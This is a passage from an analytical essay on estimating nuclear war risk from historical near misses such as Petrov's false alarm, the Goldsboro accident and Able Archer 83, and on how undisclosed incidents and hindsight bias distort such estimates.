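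The details are less certain, because no log of the incident exists and Petrov received a reprimand for his paperwork. Nearly everything about the telephone calls comes from his own later interviews. PIR Center lists several differences between these interviews. In some, Petrov said his instructions forbade him to rely on the operators who watched for missiles on visual monitors, while in others he said it helped him decide that they had seen nothing. He also told a Russian newspaper about a red button that had no wires and sat under a sealed metal cap, but Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, says the control centre never had one. Petrov gave several reasons for leaving the army, including his wife's health and the logbook.

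PIR Center thinks Petrov embellished the story. The changes in his account also look like the ordinary drift of memory that psychologists found in John Dean and in people who remembered 11 September. PIR Center claims the army discharged Petrov for revealing the incident without permission, but Petrov said he had kept quiet for ten years, and Votintsev spoke first.

Only some of these differences affect p. If Petrov had good reasons to disbelieve the alarm, other officers would probably have disbelieved it too. One reason he gave the Associated Press was that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. But the radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so it would have shown nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack.

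His other reasons were better. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so it would have made little sense for the Americans to start a war with so few. The alarm also passed 28 or 29 internal checks so cleanly that he became suspicious. According to Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022), he had spent several weeks fixing faults in the main computer, and twelve of the satellites had already failed. Data from other satellites matched the first warning, but those satellites belonged to the same system, so the match was weak evidence of an attack.

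### If Petrov had confirmed the alarm

Petrov could not launch anything. Several people who accept his account still doubt that he prevented a war, because many others would also have had to mistake the alarm for a real attack. The chain of command above him ran through the headquarters of the early-warning force, the command of the air defence forces and the General Staff to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. The computer may already have sent the alarm up the chain without waiting for him. Lewis and colleagues think that Petrov's superiors might also have concluded that the alarm was false. They cite General Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, for the view that false alarms were frequent. Officers who had seen many of them would have been harder to convince that an attack was real.

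The leaders' plans were another barrier to a launch. The Soviet Union had built its forces to survive an attack and then retaliate, and in the 1980s it was only beginning to prepare them to fire while enemy warheads were still landing. Under either plan, the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. An alarm should have led at most to a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to receive a launch order. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leaders would at least have waited for the radars to confirm the attack. Lata adds that the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the decision process.

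Dvorkin and Lata both served in the armed forces whose safety record is in question, so they had some reason to play down the danger. But Chatham House, which thinks the false alarm could easily have led to war, also says Soviet policy was to launch under attack, not on warning alone.

Bruce Blair, the specialist on nuclear command who found the Okinawa story plausible, took the opposite view. OccupySF's *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that leaders who heard that an attack was under way, and had only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. Blair (2014) explains why he didn't trust the official plans, arguing that a few weapons could have killed the leaders of either superpower or cut them off from their forces, and that both governments kept this secret. A leader who fears that an attack would leave him unable to retaliate has a strong reason to fire before it lands.

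The declassified studies that Blair discusses in that passage concern Washington's vulnerability, so they are only indirect evidence of what Moscow would have done. Even so, written plans are a poor guide to how frightened people behave. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew Andropov, worried that a confirmed alarm might have persuaded the Soviet leadership to strike first. The rules about waiting for explosions would not have prevented such a strike.

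The two views lead to very different estimates. The figures in this table are rough guesses, meant to show where the difference comes from.

| Step towards war | Sceptical view | Blair's view | Middle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty officer confirms the alarm | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Headquarters and the General Staff believe it | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| The leaders launch before any explosion | 1% | 80% | 5% |
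| Closeness (p) | 0.05% | 20% | 0.5% |

Even if any other officer would certainly have confirmed the alarm, p would only double. The 400-fold gap between the first two columns comes entirely from assumptions about what people above Petrov would have done, which we can't learn from his interviews.

The middle estimate of half a percent seems fair, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. The evidence about Soviet plans favours the sceptics, but 0.05 percent seems too low given the tension of that autumn. Averaged over 80 years, the incident adds about 0.006 percentage points to the yearly risk of war if its probability of leading to war was half a percent, and 0.25 points if it was 20 percent. Graves's figure of 44 percent for an incident of this kind is more than twice the figure based on Blair's view.

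### The switch at Goldsboro

Physical barriers can also be hard to judge, though they should be easier than human ones because engineers can test a switch thousands of times. An accident in North Carolina in 1961 illustrates the difficulty.

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs leaked fuel and broke up in the air near Goldsboro. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons. As one bomb left the disintegrating plane, it went through much of the sequence that would have followed a deliberate drop. Its parachute opened, and it came down almost intact. The other bomb's parachute didn't open, and the bomb smashed into a field.

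In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' non-nuclear parts, wrote a memo about the accident. It corrected a popular book by the physicist Ralph Lapp, which claimed that five of six safety devices had failed. Jones counted four devices, and three of them had not prevented the sequence from running. The fourth, a low-voltage switch that the crew had to set from "safe" to "arm", had stopped the bomb that came down by parachute from exploding. He thought a short circuit could plausibly have bypassed the switch as the plane broke up, and concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert. The memo became public in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it.

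Michael Maggelet and James Oskins, who have written a history of American nuclear weapons accidents, replied that the bomb was further from exploding than Jones had suggested. They pointed out that its high-voltage battery had never started, so the firing circuit had no charge. But the battery didn't start because the switch was still on "safe", so counting the switch and the battery as two barriers would count the same one twice.

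The argument about the other bomb was over its switch. Jack ReVelle, who led the team that recovered the bombs, remembered his sergeant finding it set to "arm". Sandia's engineers thought the impact had moved the switch, and the rest of the arming sequence had not finished because the parachute had not opened.

Charles Burks, another Sandia engineer, recalled some thirty incidents in which someone or something had mistakenly operated a switch like the one on the first bomb. That count doesn't give a failure rate unless we also know how many of these switches were in service and for how long. The crash could also have damaged the switch and its wiring while setting off the rest of the sequence, so a failure rate measured on a workbench would be too low.

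According to Lewis and colleagues, a 1957 study for the armed forces called for the chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident to be below one in 10 million over the weapon's ten-year life. If one bomb in 10,000 went through a crash like Goldsboro in that time, meeting that standard would require the last switch to fail in fewer than one such crash in 1,000, and Jones plainly did not think it was that reliable.

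A nuclear explosion at Goldsboro would have been a catastrophe in itself, but it would not necessarily have started a war. For war to follow, President Kennedy's government, then four days into office, would have had to mistake the accident for a Soviet attack and retaliate, even though it would have known that an American bomber carrying hydrogen bombs had just crashed there. The accident therefore has one p for a nuclear explosion and a much smaller one for nuclear war.

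### Luck or good judgement

Historians disagree about whether cases like these came close to catastrophe. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. In several of their cases, someone prevented disaster by ignoring instructions, which no government had planned for or can count on next time. They also warn that there may have been more cases than the 13 they describe, because the people responsible for mistakes rarely want to discuss them.

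In his own work on luck, Benoît Pelopidas, one of the four authors, distinguishes crises that ended well because the controls worked from those that ended well even though the controls failed, or for unrelated reasons. People who assume that a good ending means good control will be overconfident in the next crisis. Survival alone is therefore poor evidence for a forecaster that any particular barrier was strong.

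Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, makes the opposing case from a longer list of 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons behaved prudently, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. The cases span different governments, technologies and decades, so one officer's luck can't explain why none led to nuclear war. Surviving all 49 also means that most of them were probably not very close.

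A few of the incidents could still have been close. If 45 carried no risk and four each had a 20 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all of them would have been 41 percent. Even sceptics often make an exception for 1962. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

A small incident from November 1962 illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code for warning of an imminent Soviet attack. He was to telephone twice, a minute apart, and blow three short breaths into the receiver each time. The calls came after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed correctly that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky and broken the code. He should have informed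 London and Washington, but he did nothing. Penkovsky's American handler also received the signal and passed it to superiors, who made further checks.

Lewis and colleagues treat this as a case in which the outcome depended on one man's judgement. But the American handler followed the procedure, and that did not lead to war either, because the next people in the chain checked. Tertrais could fairly count both as evidence of prudence. The same is true of the night in June 1980 when a faulty computer chip produced a report of 2,200 Soviet missiles. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned that no other warning system had detected them. A minute is very little time, but comparing the warning systems was a planned safeguard, and it worked.

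The disagreement is largely about whether to count a careful person as part of the safeguards or as luck. The answer depends on how often someone else in the same position would have acted differently. If nineteen out of twenty duty officers would have done what Petrov did, the Soviet Union had a good safeguard. But Petrov thought that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on as real. If he was right, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty that night.

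This could be tested roughly with a noise audit, which Chatham House recommends. In a noise audit, many similar experts judge the same case to show how much their judgements vary. An early-warning command could show a hundred duty officers data like Petrov's without telling them how the incident ended. Officers might be calmer in a drill than in a real alarm, so the result would probably make the barrier look too strong, but it would still be better evidence than one man's memory.

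### What knowing the ending does to judgement

Everyone who estimates p today knows that nuclear war did not follow. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgments of its probability. He gave people a description of an early 19th-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He also told some of them how the war had supposedly ended, giving different groups different endings. People tended to rate an ending as more likely if they had been told it happened, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

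Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the participants tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events that they believed had happened. Someone who took part in a nuclear crisis may likewise remember, years later, having been more confident of peace than he was.

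The opposite error is also possible. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked specialists to estimate, for successive days of the Cuban missile crisis, how likely it had been to end peacefully or violently. Some specialists judged the violent endings as a single category, while others had to break them down by location, death toll and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Spelling out these alternatives raised the total probability specialists gave to a violent ending. The effect was stronger among those with a more open-minded style of thinking.

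Either group's estimate could be the more accurate one. A person who had never thought about how the crisis could go wrong might estimate a 10 percent chance of violence, then reasonably raise that estimate after seeing the possibilities. But someone who gives 5 percent to each of six violent endings has given violence a 30 percent chance in total, perhaps only because they felt each ending should get some probability. Tetlock and Lebow found that the probabilities could add up to more than 100 percent, so at least some of the increase was an error.

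Barrier analysis is open to both problems. Listing many routes to war can push p up, because the analyst gives each route a small probability that it might not have received otherwise. p can also come out too low if the analyst lists many barriers on one route, since six barriers that each fail half the time give a p of only 1.6 percent. Analysts can check their estimate by separately estimating the chance of a safe ending and seeing whether the two figures add up to 100 percent. They could also work from a record that stops just before the incident ends, much as the reactor precursor programme looks at which equipment had failed.

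Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that a near miss can also reassure people. Participants in one experiment evaluated the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and higher than the one who failed.

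In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people who notice mainly that nothing bad happened tend to take more risk after a near miss, while people who notice how easily it could have gone wrong take more care. Two retired officers may therefore describe the same night differently, one saying that the system worked and the other that the world nearly ended, so a forecaster should ask both which barriers were left.

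### The odds that participants gave

Some participants have given their own numerical estimates of the danger. Most of these figures measure something other than p, though they seem to measure it directly.

| Who gave the odds | What the odds were for | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy, according to Sorensen | War with the Soviet Union in 1962 | Between 1 in 3 and even |
| McGeorge Bundy | Escalation to nuclear war in 1962 | 1 in 100 |
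| Petrov | The alarm being a real attack | 50-50 |
| American intelligence in 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward | A Russian order to use tactical nuclear weapons, if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson | 50% |

Petrov thought there was a 50-50 chance that the missiles were real. This figure is easily misread as the chance that a false alarm would lead to war, but it is relevant to that chance only because it suggests that another officer might have believed the computer.

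If a war over Cuba had a 50 percent chance of going nuclear, which is plausible given the battlefield weapons on the island, Kennedy's range implies a 17 to 25 percent chance of nuclear war. Kennedy knew better than anyone what he was willing to do, but he could only guess what Khrushchev would do. Bundy gave his figure in a 1988 book, when he had known for 25 years that the crisis ended peacefully. That is one reason to think his figure is too low. Another is that there were Soviet weapons he hadn't heard of.

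Events can easily be read as proving Bundy right. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) argues that Kennedy exaggerated the threat from the missiles, because the United States later lived with a Soviet arsenal more than ten times as large. That is a reasonable argument about whether the missiles were worth a confrontation, but a weaker one about how dangerous the confrontation was once it had begun.

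The peaceful ending is only modest evidence that the risk was low. Peace had a 50 to 67 percent chance if the chance of war was between one in three and even, and a 99 percent chance if it was one in 100. Peace was therefore between 1.5 and 2 times as likely under the lower estimate. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally plausible beforehand should now give the lower one a probability of 60 to 66 percent.

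A forecaster with no reason to prefer either man could take the geometric mean of 1 and 20 percent, which is about 4.5 percent. A closeness of 5 to 10 percent for the Cuban missile crisis seems reasonable after allowing for what Bundy didn't know. That is at least ten times the middle estimate for Petrov's false alarm. The crisis lasted for days and gave many people a chance to start a war, while the false alarm was over in less than half an hour.

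According to the Carnegie Endowment's report of Woodward's account, American intelligence saw a 50 percent chance of Russian nuclear use only if Ukrainian forces surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson. If the chance of encirclement was one in five, the overall chance of nuclear use was 10 percent, and full-scale nuclear war would have required further steps. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later spoke of the possibility of Russian nuclear use rising from 5 to 15 percent, but he seems to have meant these numbers as an illustration.

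Nobody can check the estimate against what happened, because Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 before Ukraine could surround its troops. The estimate may also have affected the outcome. It alarmed President Biden, and his government began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences of using a nuclear weapon.

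## How many near misses remain hidden

The last term in the sum for the yearly risk is u, the risk from incidents that never became public. Forecasters can argue about B-59 or Petrov's alarm because somebody eventually talked about them, but they have no such cases for u. They have to work out how incidents become known and guess how many never do.

### Six steps from an incident to a list

The disclosure filter is everything that determines whether an incident becomes public. For an incident to reach a forecaster through official files, someone has to notice it, write it down, keep the record, release it, find it among thousands of others, and recognise that the incident was dangerous. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, 26 percent of incidents get through (0.8 to the power of six), so there are almost four incidents for every known one. If a secretive government releases a tenth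 of its records and the other five steps succeed 80 percent of the time, 3.3 percent get through, so there are about thirty incidents for every known one.

Even a fire in a missile silo can go unnoticed. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver describes a maintenance crew who went to check a faulty sensor at a Wyoming air base in 2008 and found that a fire had destroyed its wires five days earlier. The warhead was undamaged.

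Crews may also notice a mistake and not write it down. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser, who wrote a history of American nuclear weapons accidents, said that ground crews at NATO bases sometimes pulled out a bomb's arming wires while unloading it, which started the arming sequence. They rarely recorded such mistakes. The physicist Harold Agnew saw one crew make this mistake in 1960 because he happened to be visiting the base.

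Records can disappear, and not always at random. The East German secret police shredded many files in late 1989 but kept papers that showed their agents as competent or as peacemakers. Other papers survive, but few people can get to them. When the National Security Archive (2025) asked the Reagan Library for a British intelligence report, the library told it to join a queue of 6,000 requests, although the State Department had already published part of the report.

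Finding a near miss in open files takes skill and time. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who uncovered several for his book *The Limits of Safety*, thought they were probably "just the tip of the iceberg". A researcher also has to recognize when a dull report describes a near miss. According to the official summary of the Goldsboro accident, one bomb's parachute opened, the bomb received little damage and no explosion occurred. The summary omits that three of the four safety devices had failed to stop the arming sequence.

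A witness can reveal a near miss without the archives, as Petrov's former commander did with the 1983 false alarm. Incidents with many witnesses are therefore probably more likely to become known, and these may also be the more dangerous ones. But dangerous incidents embarrass senior people, who can keep files closed. So the hidden incidents could be milder or worse than the known ones.

If there are four real incidents for every known one, the risk is less than four times as high, because the hidden incidents also ended safely. In the earlier example with a Beta(1, 9) prior, increasing the number of survived incidents from 10 to 40 raised the yearly risk from 0.63 to 1.0 percent, which would make u about 0.4 percent.

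### Able Archer 83 and its documents

In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the script, Soviet forces invaded several European countries and then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes. The nuclear part ran from 7 to 11 November. NATO held the exercise every year, but this time it used new message formats and pretended to move its forces through every stage of alert.

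The Soviet military reacted more strongly than usual. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, a halt to nearly all other flying from 4 to 10 November, and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided not to raise the American alert in response.

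The first official judgement, a secret American intelligence estimate written in May 1984 by the CIA's Soviet specialist Fritz Ermarth, concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The State Department then asked for a version to share with NATO allies, and that version left out Able Archer. In June the CIA's director, William Casey, expressed more concern in a memorandum to President Reagan, who called the events "really scary".

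The public heard about the episode in 1988 from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had spied for Britain. He said Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. In January 1989 Perroots, who was retiring as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, sent colleagues a memorandum complaining that they had never taken the danger seriously enough. In response, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers with access to secret intelligence, investigated the episode.

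The board interviewed more than 75 people and reported in February 1990. It called the 1984 estimate overconfident and concluded that the Americans might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive asked for the report in 2004, and an appeals panel released it in October 2015 with most of the intercepted communications blacked out.

The National Security Archive then asked for the memorandum that had started the investigation. According to the Archive (2022), the Defense Intelligence Agency told a court that it had lost its copy. State Department historians found another in CIA files and published it in February 2021 in a volume of the official history *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The memorandum reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In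 the CIA's reply, published in the same volume, two senior officials called the episode worrisome and accepted that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended a dangerous American alert.

The CIA refused to release its own copy of the memorandum, even though the text was already in print. A federal judge upheld the refusal in October 2022, on the grounds that the CIA had not properly taken part in the State Department's disclosure. An appeals court affirmed that decision on 7 June 2024 (Department of Justice, *Nat’l Sec. Archive v. CIA*, 2024).

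Meanwhile, the volume had disappeared from the State Department's website. The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* reports that it reappeared in January 2025 without 15 pages on Able Archer. The missing pages included Perroots's memorandum and the CIA's reply. An official cited the court rulings and told the *Washington Post* that the department didn't have to announce the change. The National Security Archive had kept a copy and republished the pages that November. A researcher with only the official volume would now find a short note about the exercise.

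### The case against a war scare

In 2020 the historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet leaders never expected an attack during the NATO exercise Able Archer. He used files from the Soviet Union's allies and interviews with Soviet officials, whereas most earlier writers had relied on Western documents. East German officers knew much of the exercise's script in advance and reported that the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about the exercise.

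Miles's best evidence is the Soviet leadership's behaviour. The Politburo held an emergency meeting on 2 September, the day after the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner. But its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic matters and, as far as the records show, did not discuss the exercise. Several officials who should have known about a war scare later said there had been none. Miles adds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons. The board dated the return to normal flying a day later, which slightly weakens that argument.

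Miles also rejects the usual explanation of how the fear arose, which is that RYaN, a KGB project that collected possible signs of a Western attack, convinced Moscow that one was coming. He found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and that its designers did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. No one has found the telegram that Gordievsky remembered.

In an exchange of letters in *War Scare*, Nate Jones and Gordon Barrass (2017) disagree about what the closed files contain. Jones, who led the National Security Archive's effort to open the files, points out that the main British report is still secret and thinks it may show even greater danger. Barrass, who had served on the British committee that assessed the intelligence, doubts that the report contains anything to support Jones's case. Barrass is better placed to know, but he is also defending a judgement he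 has already published.

Jones also argues that the important conversations could have taken place outside the Politburo, around the sick Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. But Andropov's security staff remembered no emergency visits, and the people he would most likely have called are among those who denied a scare. These accounts are considerable evidence against a scare among the top leaders, though not conclusive, because Soviet officers may have been reluctant to admit fear and the KGB's archives remain closed.

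The dispute is easier to judge if we consider the Soviet leaders separately from the forces in the field. Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness, but he explains this as a normal response to a large exercise and a precaution over a Soviet national holiday. Perroots worried about what would have happened if American forces had responded with an alert of their own. That could have been dangerous even if nobody in the Politburo had been thinking about Able Archer.

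### How each release should have moved an estimate

The forecaster in the table starts with a 10 percent chance that Soviet leaders feared an attack and a 20 percent chance that air units in Central Europe readied nuclear weapons for use. These percentages are rough judgements of how likely each claim is to be true, not of the chance of war.

| What became public | Leaders feared an attack | Air units readied nuclear weapons |
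|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 20% |
| Gordievsky's account, 1988 | 25% | 20% |
| The board's report, 2015 | 33% | 71% |
| Miles's research, 2020 | 9% | 71% |
| Perroots's memorandum and the CIA's reply, 2021 | 9% | 91% |
| Court rulings, 2022 and 2024 | 9% | 91% |
| Removal of the 15 pages, 2025 | 9% | 91% |

Gordievsky's account gets a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the leaders' fear being real, because he had some access to KGB traffic but also had reasons to make his information sound important. The board's report gets only 1.5 on that question because it drew partly on Gordievsky, and because the 1984 estimate had reached the opposite conclusion from much of the same intelligence. Miles's evidence gets one fifth, assuming a 20 percent chance that real fear would have left no trace in the records and memoirs he used.

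For the air units, the board's report gets a ratio of 10 because it rested on intercepted messages and other intelligence from the time. The 2021 documents get a ratio of 4 because they repeat some of that intelligence. The CIA's admission is still stronger evidence than another statement from Perroots would be, because the CIA had previously played down the episode.

The rulings should not change either number. The judges decided whether the CIA could withhold its copy, not whether Perroots was right, and the agency would probably protect its intelligence methods whether a memorandum was alarming or dull. The deletion doesn't change the numbers either, because the text had been public for four years. But it is some evidence that other records of this kind remain closed, so a forecaster should raise u slightly.

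Suppose there was a one in four chance that another officer would have secured an American alert, and a one in 100 chance that the two alerts would have led to nuclear war. The closeness of the air force alert was then 0.25 percent. If the leaders really feared an attack, 5 percent might be fairer. Weighting these figures by the final row gives about 0.7 percent, close to the middle estimate for Petrov's alarm. Two-thirds of that comes from the claim that the leaders feared an attack, so Miles's dispute with Jones still matters a great deal even though the claim is probably false.

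### Thirty-two accidents and 1,200 weapons

The American government has published an official count of its nuclear weapons accidents, which can be compared with what its own files contain. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* lists 32 accidents from 1950 to 1980. People often compare this count with a much larger number from a study for Sandia, which the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* gives as at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

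Dividing one number by the other would be a mistake, because the first is a count of accidents and the second is a count of weapons. One accident can involve several weapons, and the crashes at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland each involved four bombs. The larger figure also includes "significant incidents" that don't meet the official definition of an accident, which requires something such as a fire, an explosion, a lost weapon or a hazard to the public.

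A document that Schlosser obtained describes about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967, while the official list has 21 accidents for the same period. Two of Sandia's leading safety engineers during the Cold War had never seen the document, and many of the events in it were new to them. Schlosser calls some of the entries trivial. The document adds about ten near misses if one in a hundred of its entries could have led to a nuclear explosion, and about a hundred if one in ten could have.

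The official list is also a poor count of near misses. In Schlosser's view, 16 of its 32 accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, often because the bomb had no nuclear core. Yet the list omits a January 1961 accident at Lakenheath in England, which both governments denied. An F-100 fighter dropped its fuel tanks while starting up, and flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb underneath. Firefighters put the fire out before the bomb's conventional explosives went off. The list does include a very similar accident at a Pacific base in 1959, although that bomb's nuclear core was nowhere near the aircraft.

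The Pentagon wrote that the list was complete to the best of its knowledge, and that a missing early accident was "possible but not likely". Its researchers also decided which events to leave out. In 1966 a warhead came off a missile in Florida, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Pentagon included the event in a public chronology in 1968, but the later researchers reclassified it as a significant incident and left it off the list.

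Other counts differ just as much. A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado cites 272 bombs involved in impacts between 1950 and 1968, 233 Navy incidents between 1965 and 1983, and a Greenpeace list of 383 accidents between 1965 and 1977. Before using any of these numbers, a forecaster should find out whether it is a count of events or weapons, and how serious an event had to be to be included.

### The countries missing from the lists

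The United States at least has files that people can sue to open. In one list of ten well-known close calls, six are mainly American, three mainly Soviet or Russian, and one involves both countries. Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea do not appear.

Those seven states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 340 years. At the American rate of six cases in 81 years, they would have had about 25 cases. Their true rate should be lower, because they have kept far fewer weapons, usually at lower readiness. But even at a tenth of the American rate, they would have had 2.5 cases on average, and the chance of having none would be about 8 percent. Secrecy therefore probably explains some of the difference. Longer lists include a few cases from these countries, such as the Israeli one in 1973, but most of the cases on them are still American or Soviet.

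The Soviet nuclear power industry shows that a secretive state can hide serious accidents. In 1975 part of the core melted in reactor 1 at the Leningrad plant. The reactor was an RBMK, the same type that exploded at Chernobyl eleven years later. Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, two Ukrainian historians, call the Leningrad accident the largest of the period before Chernobyl and a precursor to it.

The two reactors shared a dangerous design fault. Water cools an RBMK and absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so when the water boils, the reaction speeds up and produces more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* explains that at Chernobyl the effect was strong enough to outweigh all the physical effects that would have slowed the reaction.

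Digges reports in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* that radio and television told people in the area of the Leningrad accident to stay indoors, but that the details are still secret. People who worked at other plants needed those details. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* counts at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl, and notes that the government kept information about them even from the industry's managers and operators.

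The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, later concluded that the critical factors behind Chernobyl included a failure to learn from operating experience and poor communication between designers, operators and regulators. American companies had also failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, but an American analyst could find the Davis-Besse report afterwards and include it in a count of precursors. Anyone who used published accidents in 1985 to estimate the risk of a Soviet reactor accident would have missed at least thirteen cases.

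### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, and in principle it also works for lists of near misses. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. They then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose one researcher lists 13 incidents and another, working independently, lists 20, with 8 in common (these numbers are invented). The second researcher found 8 of the first one's 13 incidents, or 62 percent. If that researcher found the same share of all incidents, then 20 is 62 percent of the total:

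total ≈ 13 × 20 / 8 ≈ 32

The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so about seven remain hidden. This estimate is very uncertain because the lists are so short. An overlap of 6 incidents would have given an estimated total of 43, and an overlap of 10 would have given 26.

Researchers read one another's work, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the second researcher copied three of the eight shared incidents from the first list and would not have found them otherwise. Without the copying, the second list would have 17 incidents, with 5 in common. The estimated total rises to 13 × 17 / 5, or about 44, and the number hidden rises from seven to 19. Able Archer appears in dozens of books and articles, but Miles traces most of the evidence for a near-war to four versions of Gordievsky's recollections. Counting those books as independent discoveries would make the record look much more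 complete than it is.

The formula can also overestimate the number of near misses. If one researcher uses only American archives and the other only Russian ones, their lists will hardly overlap, even if each includes nearly every incident in its archives. If the lists share only one incident, the formula gives a total of 260.

The overlap between two researchers' lists cannot reveal incidents that neither had any chance of finding, such as one whose witnesses are dead and whose only record a government has burned. Published lists also define near misses differently, so a forecaster would need to apply one definition to all of them before comparing them. Even then, the result is best treated as a minimum.

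### Why recent decades look safer than they may be

Many of the best-known nuclear near misses date from the 1960s to the 1980s. This may be partly because the world has become safer, but the same pattern would appear if the danger had stayed the same and files took decades to open. The board's report on Able Archer became public 25 years after it was completed, and Perroots's memorandum became public after 32 years.

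In this invented example, ten incidents happen in every decade, and older ones are more likely to be public by now.

| Decade | Real incidents | Chance that each is public today | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| 1980s | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 1990s | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| 2000s | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 2010s | 10 | 10% | 1 |

The number of known incidents falls by five-sixths even though incidents are just as frequent. A forecaster could correct for this by dividing each decade's count by the chance that an incident from that decade has been disclosed, but the result for recent decades would be nearly useless. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of being public, one known incident is compatible with an actual total of anywhere from one to about 45.

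A better test compares decades using records that don't depend on public release. The Pentagon's researchers compiled their list of accidents from internal files in the winter of 1980–81, so it should cover the 1970s about as completely as the 1960s. The list has 30 accidents up to March 1968 and only two after that. This drop is probably real, since most of the earlier accidents involved aircraft and the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air after the Thule crash in January 1968.

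No comparable evidence exists for false alarms after the mid-1980s, when the published American figures end, so outsiders cannot tell whether better sensors have made serious alarms rarer. A forecaster who claims that the risk has fallen should cite a specific change, such as the end of the airborne alert, rather than a shortage of recent accounts.

### Stories that spread too well

Some incidents get too much attention. Publishers and broadcasters prefer stories about near-catastrophes, and each retelling can add details. Miles found claims that Margaret Thatcher took part in Able Archer, but her diary shows that she spent two days of the exercise's nuclear phase in meetings in Bonn. A 2018 biography of Gordievsky called the episode a "terrifying Mexican standoff", but also quotes him as saying it was "not a cause of urgent concern".

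A forecaster should remove false stories before estimating how many real incidents are missing. If a list has 25 incidents with an average reliability of 60 percent, about 15 of them happened. At a disclosure rate of 26 percent, those 15 imply about 57 real incidents. Treating all 25 as true would imply 95.

Exaggerating how close an incident came to war can distort the result more than overlooking hidden incidents. A forecaster who accepted the dramatic version of Able Archer would set r at 1 and p at 5 percent, giving the incident more than seven times the weight it had when the leaders and the air units were treated separately. Allowing for three hidden incidents for every known one raised the total risk in the earlier example by only 60 percent.

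## Whether our own survival distorts the record

Every Cold War incident that a forecaster can study, including any that may yet come to light, ended without a nuclear war between the superpowers. This could distort the record in two ways. The first is survivorship bias, the error of studying only the surviving cases as if they were all the cases. The second is an observer-selection effect, which arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them.

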